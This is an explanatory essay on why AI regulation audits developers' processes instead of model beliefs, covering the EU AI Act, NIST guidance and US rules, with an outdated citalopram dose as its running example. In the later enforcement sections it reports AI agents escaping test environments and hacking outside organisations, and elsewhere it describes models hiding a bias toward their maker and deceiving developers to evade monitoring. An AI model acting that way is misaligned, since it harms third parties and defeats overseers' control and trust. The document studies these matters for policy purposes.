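# Why AI regulation checks developers' processes rather than what models believe

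## What an audit can check: procedures, performance, and a model's beliefs and values

AI regulation consists of the laws, standards and official guidance through which governments try to control how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it relies on audits. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit as an independent and methodical effort to gather evidence about what an entity does or is like, weigh it, and report the outcome to those with a stake in it. The entity can be a company, a procedure or a computer system, and what the audit can establish depends largely on which of these the auditor examines.

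A process audit checks how an organisation develops, documents and manages an AI system. A content audit checks what the system's model asserts, holds true or values against a stated standard. Most AI rules call for process checks, and few cover content. Either kind of audit can be internal or external. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe that outsiders put little trust in audits by a company's own staff, partly because companies seldom publish the results.

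Suppose, for example, that a hospital group runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines, and that its language model still treats 60 mg a day as the maximum dose of the antidepressant citalopram (brand name Celexa). Until August 2011, the drug's American label said that certain patients may require that dose. The FDA (2011), the US drug regulator, then warned against any dose above 40 mg a day, because high doses can disturb the heart's rhythm and studies had shown no added benefit against depression. A follow-up notice from the FDA (2012) gives 20 mg as the maximum for patients over 60. US pharmacies dispensed about 31.5 million prescriptions for the drug in 2011. A 68-year-old who asks the chatbot about the limit would get a figure three times too high.

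### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build one. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through a network of simple processing units. Whenever the network predicts badly, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units affect one another. No engineer enters "citalopram, maximum 40 mg" as a pharmacist would in a database. Whatever the finished model outputs about citalopram comes from the labels, textbooks and web pages in the training text, and nobody chose the mix of those sources for each drug.

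Older text tends to appear more often in training data because it has had longer to spread. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions on which Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews, had changed its verdict. The models gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time. The researchers then searched one model's open training data and found that it mentioned the older reviews more often than the newer ones. They consider this a likely cause, but did not test it by retraining a model.

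Later models do better. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested a range of models on 721 multiple-choice questions about revised guidelines. GPT-5 picked the current recommendation about 71% of the time and the outdated one about 15%. Accuracy fell gradually as the guidance got newer, without dropping sharply at the date when the training text ended. This pattern suggests that a change from 2011 is among the easier ones. A leading model of 2026 would probably get citalopram right, and would be more likely to get a dose wrong if it had changed last year. Citalopram serves as the example here because its record is so clear.

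After pre-training, the developer trains the model towards desired behaviour in a stage called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on worked examples, while reinforcement learning rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, often using human ratings. Post-training affects how a model writes as well as what it says. Vladika and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o habitually wrote that "studies have shown" an effect without naming a study, and they suspect that it acquired the habit during post-training.

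Last, a company combines the model with other software (a chat window, filters, perhaps a search tool) to make a system that people can use. The hospital's chatbot is a system, and the belief about citalopram is in the model. A company can change the system without changing the model.

### Three kinds of rule

Regulators had to choose what to check long before chatbots existed. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by which stage of a firm's work they target. Technology-based rules target the firm's actions and prescribe equipment or steps. Performance standards target the output and set a measurable result, but let the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based rules target the planning stage and require the firm to plan for and manage risk, also by means it chooses.

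Their leading example is food. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does little against microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to list the hazards in their own production, find the points where each could be controlled, set and monitor limits at those points, correct failures and keep records. The plant chooses the limits and the methods. Inspectors review the plan and the records, but they may also take samples, and a plant that ships contaminated meat is in violation even if its paperwork is in order. The food regime is therefore less purely procedural than its name suggests, because inspectors can test the product as well as review the plan.

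Under a technology-based rule, the hospital might have to fetch the official label before the chatbot answers any question about a dose. A performance standard might allow the chatbot to misstate the maximum dose in one of every thousand answers. Under management-based regulation, the hospital would name wrong doses as a hazard, choose its own tests, put someone in charge and log the errors. Coglianese and Lazer recommend this approach where firms differ widely and regulators cannot easily measure outputs.

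The technology-based rule helps less than one would expect. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models old recommendations together with evidence from the updated guidelines. The test covered 1,709 revisions, of which 152 concerned doses or schedules. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98.0% of cases but incorporated it fully in only 77.9%. Many of the shortfalls were harmless omissions, since 91.6% of its answers were still clinically correct, but roughly one answer in twelve was clinically wrong even though the model had the updated evidence. When the researchers told a much smaller model to prioritise the new evidence, it repeated less outdated advice, but its rate of full incorporation barely changed.

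### Three levels of audit

Mökander and colleagues distinguish three kinds of audit by what each examines. A governance audit examines the organisation that develops the model: its management structures, its records of how the model was developed, and who is responsible for what. A model audit examines the model itself, after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a particular use. An application audit examines a product built on the model, checking whether its purpose is legal and how it affects users, and continues after release. They call governance audits process-oriented and the other two performance-oriented.

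The levels also differ in the access they need. Governance auditors need full access to the developer's organization, including staff, documents and training data. Model auditors need white-box access, which lets them inspect and alter the model's weights and observe its internal activity. Much of an application audit needs only black-box access, where the auditor sees just the inputs and outputs.

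A governance auditor at the hospital's supplier might find everything in order. The risk file lists outdated medical advice as a hazard, names a responsible manager, and records which tests the company ran and when. The file could be accurate and conscientiously prepared, but it doesn't show what the model outputs about citalopram. This is consistent with Mökander and colleagues, who assign the hazard of misinformation mainly to the model and application levels.

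A model auditor would come closer to checking what a model believes, but could still miss a particular false belief. Mökander and colleagues want such auditors to measure truthfulness, among other properties, but they mean overall truthfulness and expressly exclude the truth of an individual statement. They do allow auditors to consider how bad the worst falsehoods are. Their sample instrument is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 test questions across 38 fields, and they caution that a strong score on it does not show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field.

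A high average score can hide an error about a single dose. If an auditor asks 1,000 questions about medicines and sets a pass mark of 95%, a model that answers 970 correctly passes, even if one of its 30 errors is about citalopram. And if the auditor drew those questions at random from 20,000 facts that a patient might need, the odds are 19 to 1 that the test didn't include citalopram. The score accurately measures the model's general quality, but that is of little use to the 68-year-old patient.

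Application auditors have the best chance of catching outdated advice, because they know that the product gives advice on medicines and can check each of the common drugs. They can also read real conversations, though a reader without the current drug label may be misled. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a confident rationale can make an outdated recommendation harder to detect, because the rationale rests on evidence that was valid under the earlier standard.

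A content audit can therefore be done at the model or application level, but it is narrower than a full audit at either level, which also covers things like security and legality. Unlike a process audit, it needs a reference standard, which is the set of correct or acceptable answers against which the auditor marks the model. For citalopram, the standard is the current label. A standard can go out of date, and an auditor who used a 2010 label would have passed the chatbot.

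### What a model states and what it relies on

If the auditor asks about citalopram and the chatbot answers 40 mg, that single answer doesn't establish what the model believes. Here, a model belief is a claim that a model treats as true across wordings and tasks and relies on when it reasons or acts. This definition doesn't depend on whether the model is conscious. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four stricter conditions, which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes knowledge as a belief that is true and especially well supported.

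In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model relies on claims planted in it. One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the true figure is 350°F. Besides asking direct questions, they had the model write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery's kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. A model that believed the claim would use the wrong temperature in all three tasks.

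The same method can test what a model believes about a drug dose. An auditor can ask how many 20 mg tablets a patient under 60 on the maximum dose of citalopram needs for thirty days. The model will answer 60 if it uses the current limit of 40 mg a day and 90 if it uses the old one. A model that gives the limit as 40 mg but answers 90 still believes the old limit.

Such splits occur. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. They also found that surgical edits, which alter the parts of a network associated with a single fact, often implanted one consequence of a claim without the rest. These experiments implanted falsehoods, and removing one may be easier. Still, a supplier that corrects the citalopram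 answer with a surgical edit should also check the tablet count.

A model's account of its own reasons is open to the same doubt. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between pairs of options and name the attribute that mattered most. Some of the options were drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how readily patients keep taking them. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each language model's choices on several hundred such problems, and it predicted new choices about 80% of the time. The attribute the language model named was the one that best explained its choice, according to the statistical model, in only 61% of cases overall and 57% of drug cases. Guessing among four attributes would have matched 25% of the time, so the stated reasons carry some information. Part of the mismatch may also come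 from errors in the statistical model, which only approximates how the language model chooses.

### Values, and the tendency to hide doubt

A model value is a stable tendency to prefer some outcomes over others when the model chooses or acts. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for preferences that reflect general principles, and infers them by asking the model or observing its behavior. The tests change one detail that should not matter. When a user who was considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than if it was OpenAI. Their answers rarely disclosed this bias. GPT models showed no such bias on that question. The paper describes many of the effects as small, and its results cannot be used to rank the companies because the researchers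 developed most of the tests on Claude models.

An auditor could try the same thing on the hospital's chatbot by asking whether to trust a certain symptom checker and changing only the name of its maker. Asking the chatbot what it values would be easier but less reliable. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that ten models declared in a questionnaire with those behind their choices in everyday dilemmas, and found that the two matched only weakly. Some developers publish a model specification, a written account of how the model is meant to behave, but an auditor can't rely on it to learn the model's values, because training may not have produced what the developer wanted.

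A model's values are among its propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it is able to do. One propensity that matters for medical advice is ultracrepidarianism, which Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) define in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* as a readiness to give opinions without the information to support them, or to pose as an expert. Suppose the chatbot gives a dose of 10 mg for some rarer drug in one conversation and 20 mg in the next, each time without a word of caution. It may be able to express uncertainty when a user asks, yet not do so unprompted. An auditor who marks single answers will record only whether each one is correct. To find out that the chatbot leaves out its uncertainty, the auditor has to repeat the question and look at how the answers are phrased.

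This fault is different from the citalopram error. In that case the model has no doubt to hide, so even a perfectly candid chatbot would still tell the patient 60 mg.

Propensities also need a different kind of measurement. More ability is always better, but a chatbot can be too cautious as well as too bold, and one that sends every question back to the doctor is no use to anyone. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each test question an acceptable range, from a lower limit *l* to an upper limit *u*. A model whose propensity is θ succeeds with probability

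P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, *a* sets how sharp the limits are, and A scales the peak to 1. The first curve pulls the probability down when the model has too little of the tendency, and the second when it has too much. At either limit the model succeeds about half the time. With enough questions of known range, the researchers can work back to the θ that best fits a model's successes and failures. Their estimates from one set of questions predicted behaviour on others.

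The weak point is the known range. Romero and colleagues have since released questions for 28 propensities. One AI model wrote and labelled the questions, and a second rated them without seeing the labels. The two models agreed exactly on the range for 30.5% of the questions, and to within one step on a seven-step scale for 83.2%. With questions of this quality, an auditor could probably tell a model that habitually guesses from a cautious one, but would have trouble ranking two models with similar propensities.

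## What the EU AI Act, NIST guidance and sector rules require to be checked

The European Union modelled its AI Act on its laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those laws, the legislature sets broad safety requirements and standards bodies work out the technical detail. The manufacturer then checks its own product, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Some riskier products must first be checked by a notified body, an outside certifier approved by a national authority.

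The EU AI Act requires the provider of a system that ranks job applicants (the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name) to manage the risk, measure how well the system performs, and document both. The Act doesn't set a figure the system must meet, as a lift standard can for the weight a cable must hold, and nobody has settled what that figure should be.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider's obligations depend on how its system is used. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that its research service updated in October 2026, describes four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and everything else, which the Act does not regulate. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini, according to their capabilities.

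A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs outside certification under EU product law. Or its use may appear in Annex III, a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and border control. A provider whose system is on the list can still judge for itself that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider then documents that assessment and registers the system.

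The hospital chatbot's tier would depend largely on how its supplier markets it. If the supplier markets it as advising individual patients on treatment, it would probably count as a medical device, and also as a high-risk system if it needs outside certification. If the supplier markets it as a general information service, the main duty would be to tell patients that they are talking to a machine.

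None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, gives the delay as 16 months for the Annex III uses and 12 months for regulated products. The new start dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

### The duties for high-risk systems

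The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act's main duties are in Articles 9 to 15 and Article 17, and most concern procedure.

Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify and estimate the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. This is management-based regulation, much as Coglianese and Lazer described it for meat plants. It also includes a performance test, since the provider must test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has already defined. The article sets no threshold, so the provider initially decides what counts as passing.

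Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider has to record where the data came from, look for harmful biases and identify gaps. This duty comes closest to the source of a false belief, since an old drug label in the training text is an error in the data. But it covers what goes into the model, not what the model learns from it. If a chatbot's supplier bought the underlying model from another company, the supplier may never see the text from which the model learned about citalopram.

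Articles 11 and 12 of the EU AI Act require technical documentation and automatic logs. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and the logs for at least six months. Both requirements are procedural, though good logs might help an investigator find out how a patient came to take 60 mg.

Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer, which in the example is the hospital, instructions that state the system's purpose, its limits and its measured accuracy. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stop it. It also warns of automation bias, the habit of relying too much on a machine's output. These design duties work best where a professional stands between the system and the person it affects, but a patient who asks the chatbot about a dose late in the evening has no professional at hand.

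Article 15 regulates performance itself by requiring a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to be robust and secure. It sets no figure, and requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which the provider specifies. A chatbot that still makes the citalopram error could therefore comply if its average accuracy counts as appropriate for giving advice on medicines.

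Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system and lists thirteen things that its written policies and instructions must cover. These include a compliance strategy, data management, incident reporting, a division of responsibilities, and testing procedures and their frequency. An auditor could confirm that all thirteen are documented without querying the model.

These articles don't require anyone to check what a model believes or which outcomes it prefers. A false belief matters if it lowers the accuracy figure or falls under a risk the provider has identified. If a provider has reason to think that a system on the market doesn't comply with the Act, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A pharmacist's complaint about citalopram could trigger that duty, but only if the error breached one of the other requirements.

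### How far firms assess themselves

Before sale, the provider has to show that the system meets these requirements. Under Article 43, the provider does this check alone for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, education and access to essential services. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product match that documentation. In all three steps, the provider compares documents and procedures with the law, although the documentation has to include test results.

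The eighth area is biometrics, which includes remote face recognition. There the provider can assess itself only if it has fully applied the relevant official standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body. AI in regulated products follows the product's existing procedure, so a medical device that already needs a notified body gets an outside check of its AI too. According to the Act's preamble, relying on self-assessment is suitable for an initial phase because professional certifiers have limited experience with these systems.

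The Act relies heavily on technical standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU commissioned and has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. A standard could therefore supply the figure that Article 15 lacks. According to the European Parliament's guide, the Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties.

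The first standard, on quality management, did not appear until October 2026, and the rest are still in development. It was ready first because organisations of every kind have used quality management standards for decades, and one for AI can borrow their structure. A standard for accuracy would need agreement on what to measure, for which use, and how many errors to allow.

### What developers of general-purpose models owe

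Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. All four duties concern procedure or disclosure. From the summary, the public can learn roughly where a model's training text came from, but nobody could work out what the model learned about a particular drug.

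Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could do damage across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models by standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft and attack.

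Article 55 requires evaluation of the model itself, not only documentation. However, the provider normally does the evaluation, and the law sets no score that the model must reach. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and by researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example on computing power and evaluation results.

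The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details how providers can comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that declines must show that it complies in some other way. The Commission has not requested harmonised standards for these models and presents the Code as a practical substitute, but following the Code doesn't bring the legal presumption of conformity that following harmonised standards would.

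EU rules come nearest to a model's values in an appendix to the Code's chapter on safety and security. When signatories look for systemic risks, they must consider the model's propensities as well as its capabilities. The appendix lists:

- misalignment with what humans intend
- misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
- a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways
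- a tendency to hallucinate, spread misinformation or obscure where information came from
- discriminatory bias
- unreliable performance
- lawlessness, meaning action without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have
- pursuit of its own goals, harmful resistance to having them changed, or power-seeking
- collusion with other AI systems
- failure to coordinate with other AI systems, or conflict with them

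Several of these items are model values, and the fourth relates to truth. A developer that took the list seriously would have to run tests like those Betley and colleagues used to find bias towards a model's own maker.

The list has limits as a content check. It tells developers which tendencies to consider as sources of risk, but not how much of each is acceptable. "Human values" has no reference standard beyond the mention of fundamental rights, so two developers could judge the same behaviour differently and both comply. The Code is also aimed at very large-scale risks. The four that every signatory must assess are loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A wrong dose for one antidepressant would hardly matter under the Code. The Code requires developers to give the AI Office a model specification, but that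 records only what the developer intended.

### The Commission's power to look inside a model

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to answer its requests for information.

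Officials evaluating a model can examine much more than documents. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets them demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and the means to inspect and alter the system's state during a conversation. This is the white-box access that Mökander and colleagues considered necessary for a model audit.

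The Commission can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether they share owners or staff with the developer or have recently had contracts with it. It can order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. This would help keep the test questions from the developer, though the model might still detect that it was being tested.

An auditor with this much access could look for false beliefs or hidden preferences. But Article 92 of the Act allows an evaluation only to assess whether a provider complies, when the information it has supplied is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. No duty requires a model to be right about citalopram, so the Commission would have no clear ground for testing that. It could test for power-seeking or a tendency to deceive as part of an investigation into loss of control.

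Staffing is a further constraint. Shortly before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Office has since gained the support of a panel of 60 independent experts and appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on matters including model testing, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 1848's copy of the Commission's announcement.

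### The first cases

The AI Office began with formal requests for information, the first of which went out on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler also reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

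Two incidents from the summer soon took priority. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, had escaped from OpenAI's test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. During another test, Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet and broken into three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

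According to Uuk, the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Most of these questions concern what the companies did. The Commission also asked about the models themselves, specifically about reports that new ones were becoming harder to monitor.

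Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has confirmed only that it has sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

These cases arose from what models tend to do. The agents broke into other people's computers while pursuing a goal. Yet the legal breach that Bloomberg's sources have in mind is the companies' failure to assess risk properly. Under the Act, the Commission can punish a developer for assessing or reducing a risk badly, but no rule makes a bad propensity an offence in itself.

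### Whether the Act reaches research testing

Both incidents happened during tests, and the Act may not apply to tests. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority, a dispute that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) brought to wider notice.

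Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary published in China, argues from the Act's definitions that the duties depend on a model's release. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before that point. A dangerous model that its developer never meant to release could therefore fall outside the duties. The commentary treats this as a structural flaw, left over from a time when lawmakers pictured a model as a finished product.

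The Commission could point out that the exclusion covers only the period before a model goes on sale, so it wouldn't protect tests of a model already on the EU market. It could also point out that the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions" and that the attack hit a real company's servers, but the Act defines such testing as a planned, temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data on a system, which describes an escape poorly. Finally, it could argue, much as Bloomberg's sources suggest, that the incidents are evidence of poor risk assessment, which is already a duty for these companies with the models they sell.

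The lawyers' reading of the Act seems better for a model that was never released. The exclusion still would not excuse the hacking, because under Article 2(8) other EU law applies during tests. The outcome also matters for any future content audit, because developers learn most about a model's propensities before release, when they can still retrain it, and on the lawyers' reading the Act doesn't cover that stage.

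### NIST's voluntary framework

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its best-known general guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI.

NIST's framework divides the work into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation assigns responsibility for AI risk and writes its policies. Under Map, it describes the system's context and purpose and identifies who could be harmed. Under Measure, it tests and tracks those risks. Under Manage, it decides which to treat first, acts on them and plans for incidents. Measure is the only function that isn't purely procedural, because it calls for evidence that a system is valid, reliable, safe and fair, among other qualities. But NIST leaves each organisation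 to decide how much risk it will tolerate, so the framework sets no pass mark.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. One of the twelve risks it describes comes close to concerning the content of a model's answers. NIST calls this risk confabulation, meaning the confident presentation of false material, and the citalopram answer is a good example. The profile suggests that organisations check the sources and citations in a system's output before and after release, and warns against judging a system by anecdotes or narrow tests. A hospital that followed this advice might well find the error, but it would have to choose the questions and the reference standard itself. Following the profile is also voluntary.

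Voluntary guidance can also acquire legal force. Under a Texas law in effect since January 2026, a company that substantially complies with the profile has a defence if its internal review uncovers a violation. The guidance is also open to political revision. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

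### Banks, medical devices and two state laws

In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to have people who did not build a model examine its assumptions, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. Examining assumptions resembles a content audit. If a mortgage model assumes that house prices never fall across the whole country, a reviewer can find that assumption in the documentation and challenge it. A reviewer can't do this with a language model, because its assumptions are not written down. In April 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that excludes generative AI.

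The rules for medical-device software give more weight to results. Before the FDA allows most moderate- and high-risk devices on the market, the maker has to submit evidence that the device is safe and effective, or that it is equivalent to one already on sale. For software that looks for strokes on brain scans, this typically means comparing its output with specialists' readings. Because those readings serve as a reference standard, the performance test also checks content, though only within one narrow task. Makers also have procedural duties, and since February 2026 the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for device manufacturers. American law exempts some software that supports doctors, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations. A chatbot for patients doesn't qualify for that exemption, but whether it counts as a device depends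 on what its maker intends it to do.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on each new model when they release it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. These duties are procedural, but one kind of incident is defined by a model's behaviour. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but this duty applies to the developer and not to the model.

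New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The checks are again procedural, and the developer chooses how to test its model.

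A few rules require outputs to be measured directly, including New York City's law on hiring software, the US government's procurement rules on political neutrality and China's standard for generative AI. In the regimes described above, content checks are rare and mostly indirect.

| Regime | Procedure | Measured performance | Model content | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, data, records, quality system | "Appropriate" accuracy, with no figure in the law | None | Applies from December 2027 and August 2028 |
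| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, incident reports | Evaluations by the developer for systemic-risk models | None required | In force; Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk framework and reports to the AI Office | Evaluations for four large-scale risks | List of propensities to consider, with no limits set | Voluntary |
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Govern, Map and Manage | Measure, with no pass mark | Suggested checks for confabulation | Voluntary |
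| US bank guidance | Independent review of models | Comparison of predictions with outcomes | Review of written assumptions | Revised in April 2026; excludes generative AI |
| US medical-device rules | Quality system | Evidence for the intended use | Only where the device's task is to give a checkable answer | In force |
| California SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports | Tests that the developer chooses | Deception of the developer counts as an incident in some cases | In force |
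| New York RAISE Act | Published framework, incident reports | Tests that the developer chooses | No separate check | Due to apply from January 2027 |

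## The view that regulators should oversee risk management

Some scholars think regulators are right to concentrate on procedure. The best known is Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who coined the term "management-based regulation" with David Lazer in 2003. Coglianese and Crum (2025) extend the theory to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They argue that AI is used in too many ways for regulators to write fixed rules for all of them. They compare a fixed rule to a guardrail, which protects drivers only if somebody knows where the road runs, and a duty to manage risk to a leash, which lets a dog explore while a person holds the other end.

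### The argument for management-based rules

Coglianese and Lazer prefer management-based rules when firms vary and results are hard to measure, because the alternatives are then difficult for the regulator to use. A technology-based rule is easy to write if firms work in similar ways and change slowly, because one good method will suit them all. A performance standard is practical if the regulator can easily measure the result it cares about, or something closely linked to it. Meat plants meet neither condition, because they differ in what they make and how they make it, and laboratory tests for bacteria are so slow that perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive.

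Coglianese and Crum think the same is true of AI. Its uses vary widely. The same language model can draft a contract, write software and answer a patient's question, and each use can cause a different kind of harm. Researchers at MIT keep a database of more than 1,000 AI risks. Regulators make rules by generalising about similar things, which is hard when AI includes both driverless cars and film recommendations.

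AI also changes quickly, and a fixed rule can fail to prevent the harm it targets or even make that harm harder to prevent. Suppose a regulator forbids developers from using data on race. A hiring model can still learn to discriminate by race using postcodes, which often correlate with it, and a developer without racial data will find the discrimination harder to detect.

A developer also knows far more about its training data, test results and customers than any agency does. A management-based rule gives the job of looking for hazards to the people best placed to find them, and it can uncover low-cost improvements that managers had not thought worth seeking.

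Finally, regulators often have no agreed measure of a good result. Coglianese and Crum argue that the outputs that matter may be too numerous to check, too hard to define, or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. EU legislators faced this problem when they required "appropriate" accuracy without giving a figure.

Coglianese and Crum want developers to follow a repeating cycle instead of fixed limits. The developer describes what its system is for, lists the ways it could fail, tests it, corrects it and starts again, while regulators or outside auditors inspect the work. Their example is a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not correctly classify her. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. Nobody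 can know whether that would have saved her, but the example shows why the approach appeals to regulators. The reviewer could have noticed the gap in the plan without understanding the software.

The argument is much weaker for narrow uses, as Coglianese and Crum acknowledge. They would expect a car's AI-assisted brakes to pass the same test as any other brakes. They could also accept a rule requiring a chatbot to respond in a set way, such as by giving a crisis hotline, when a user asks how to harm themselves.

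Drug doses look like another exception. The current labels are public, and an auditor can easily ask a chatbot about every drug on a hospital's list. Coglianese and Lazer note that the results of one part of a problem may be easy to measure even when the rest are not. By their reasoning, a regulator could let the developer of a general-purpose model manage most of the model's risks and still set a performance standard for the doses that the hospital's chatbot states.

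### Procedures in court

Process rules are also easier to enforce in court. An agency that fines a company has to prove the breach, and the company has to be able to contest it. Documents and witnesses can usually settle whether a developer kept its logs for six months or tested a model before release. To prove that a model holds a false belief, the agency would first have to persuade a judge that its method of identifying beliefs is sound. The company could then call an expert who had worded the questions differently and got a different answer.

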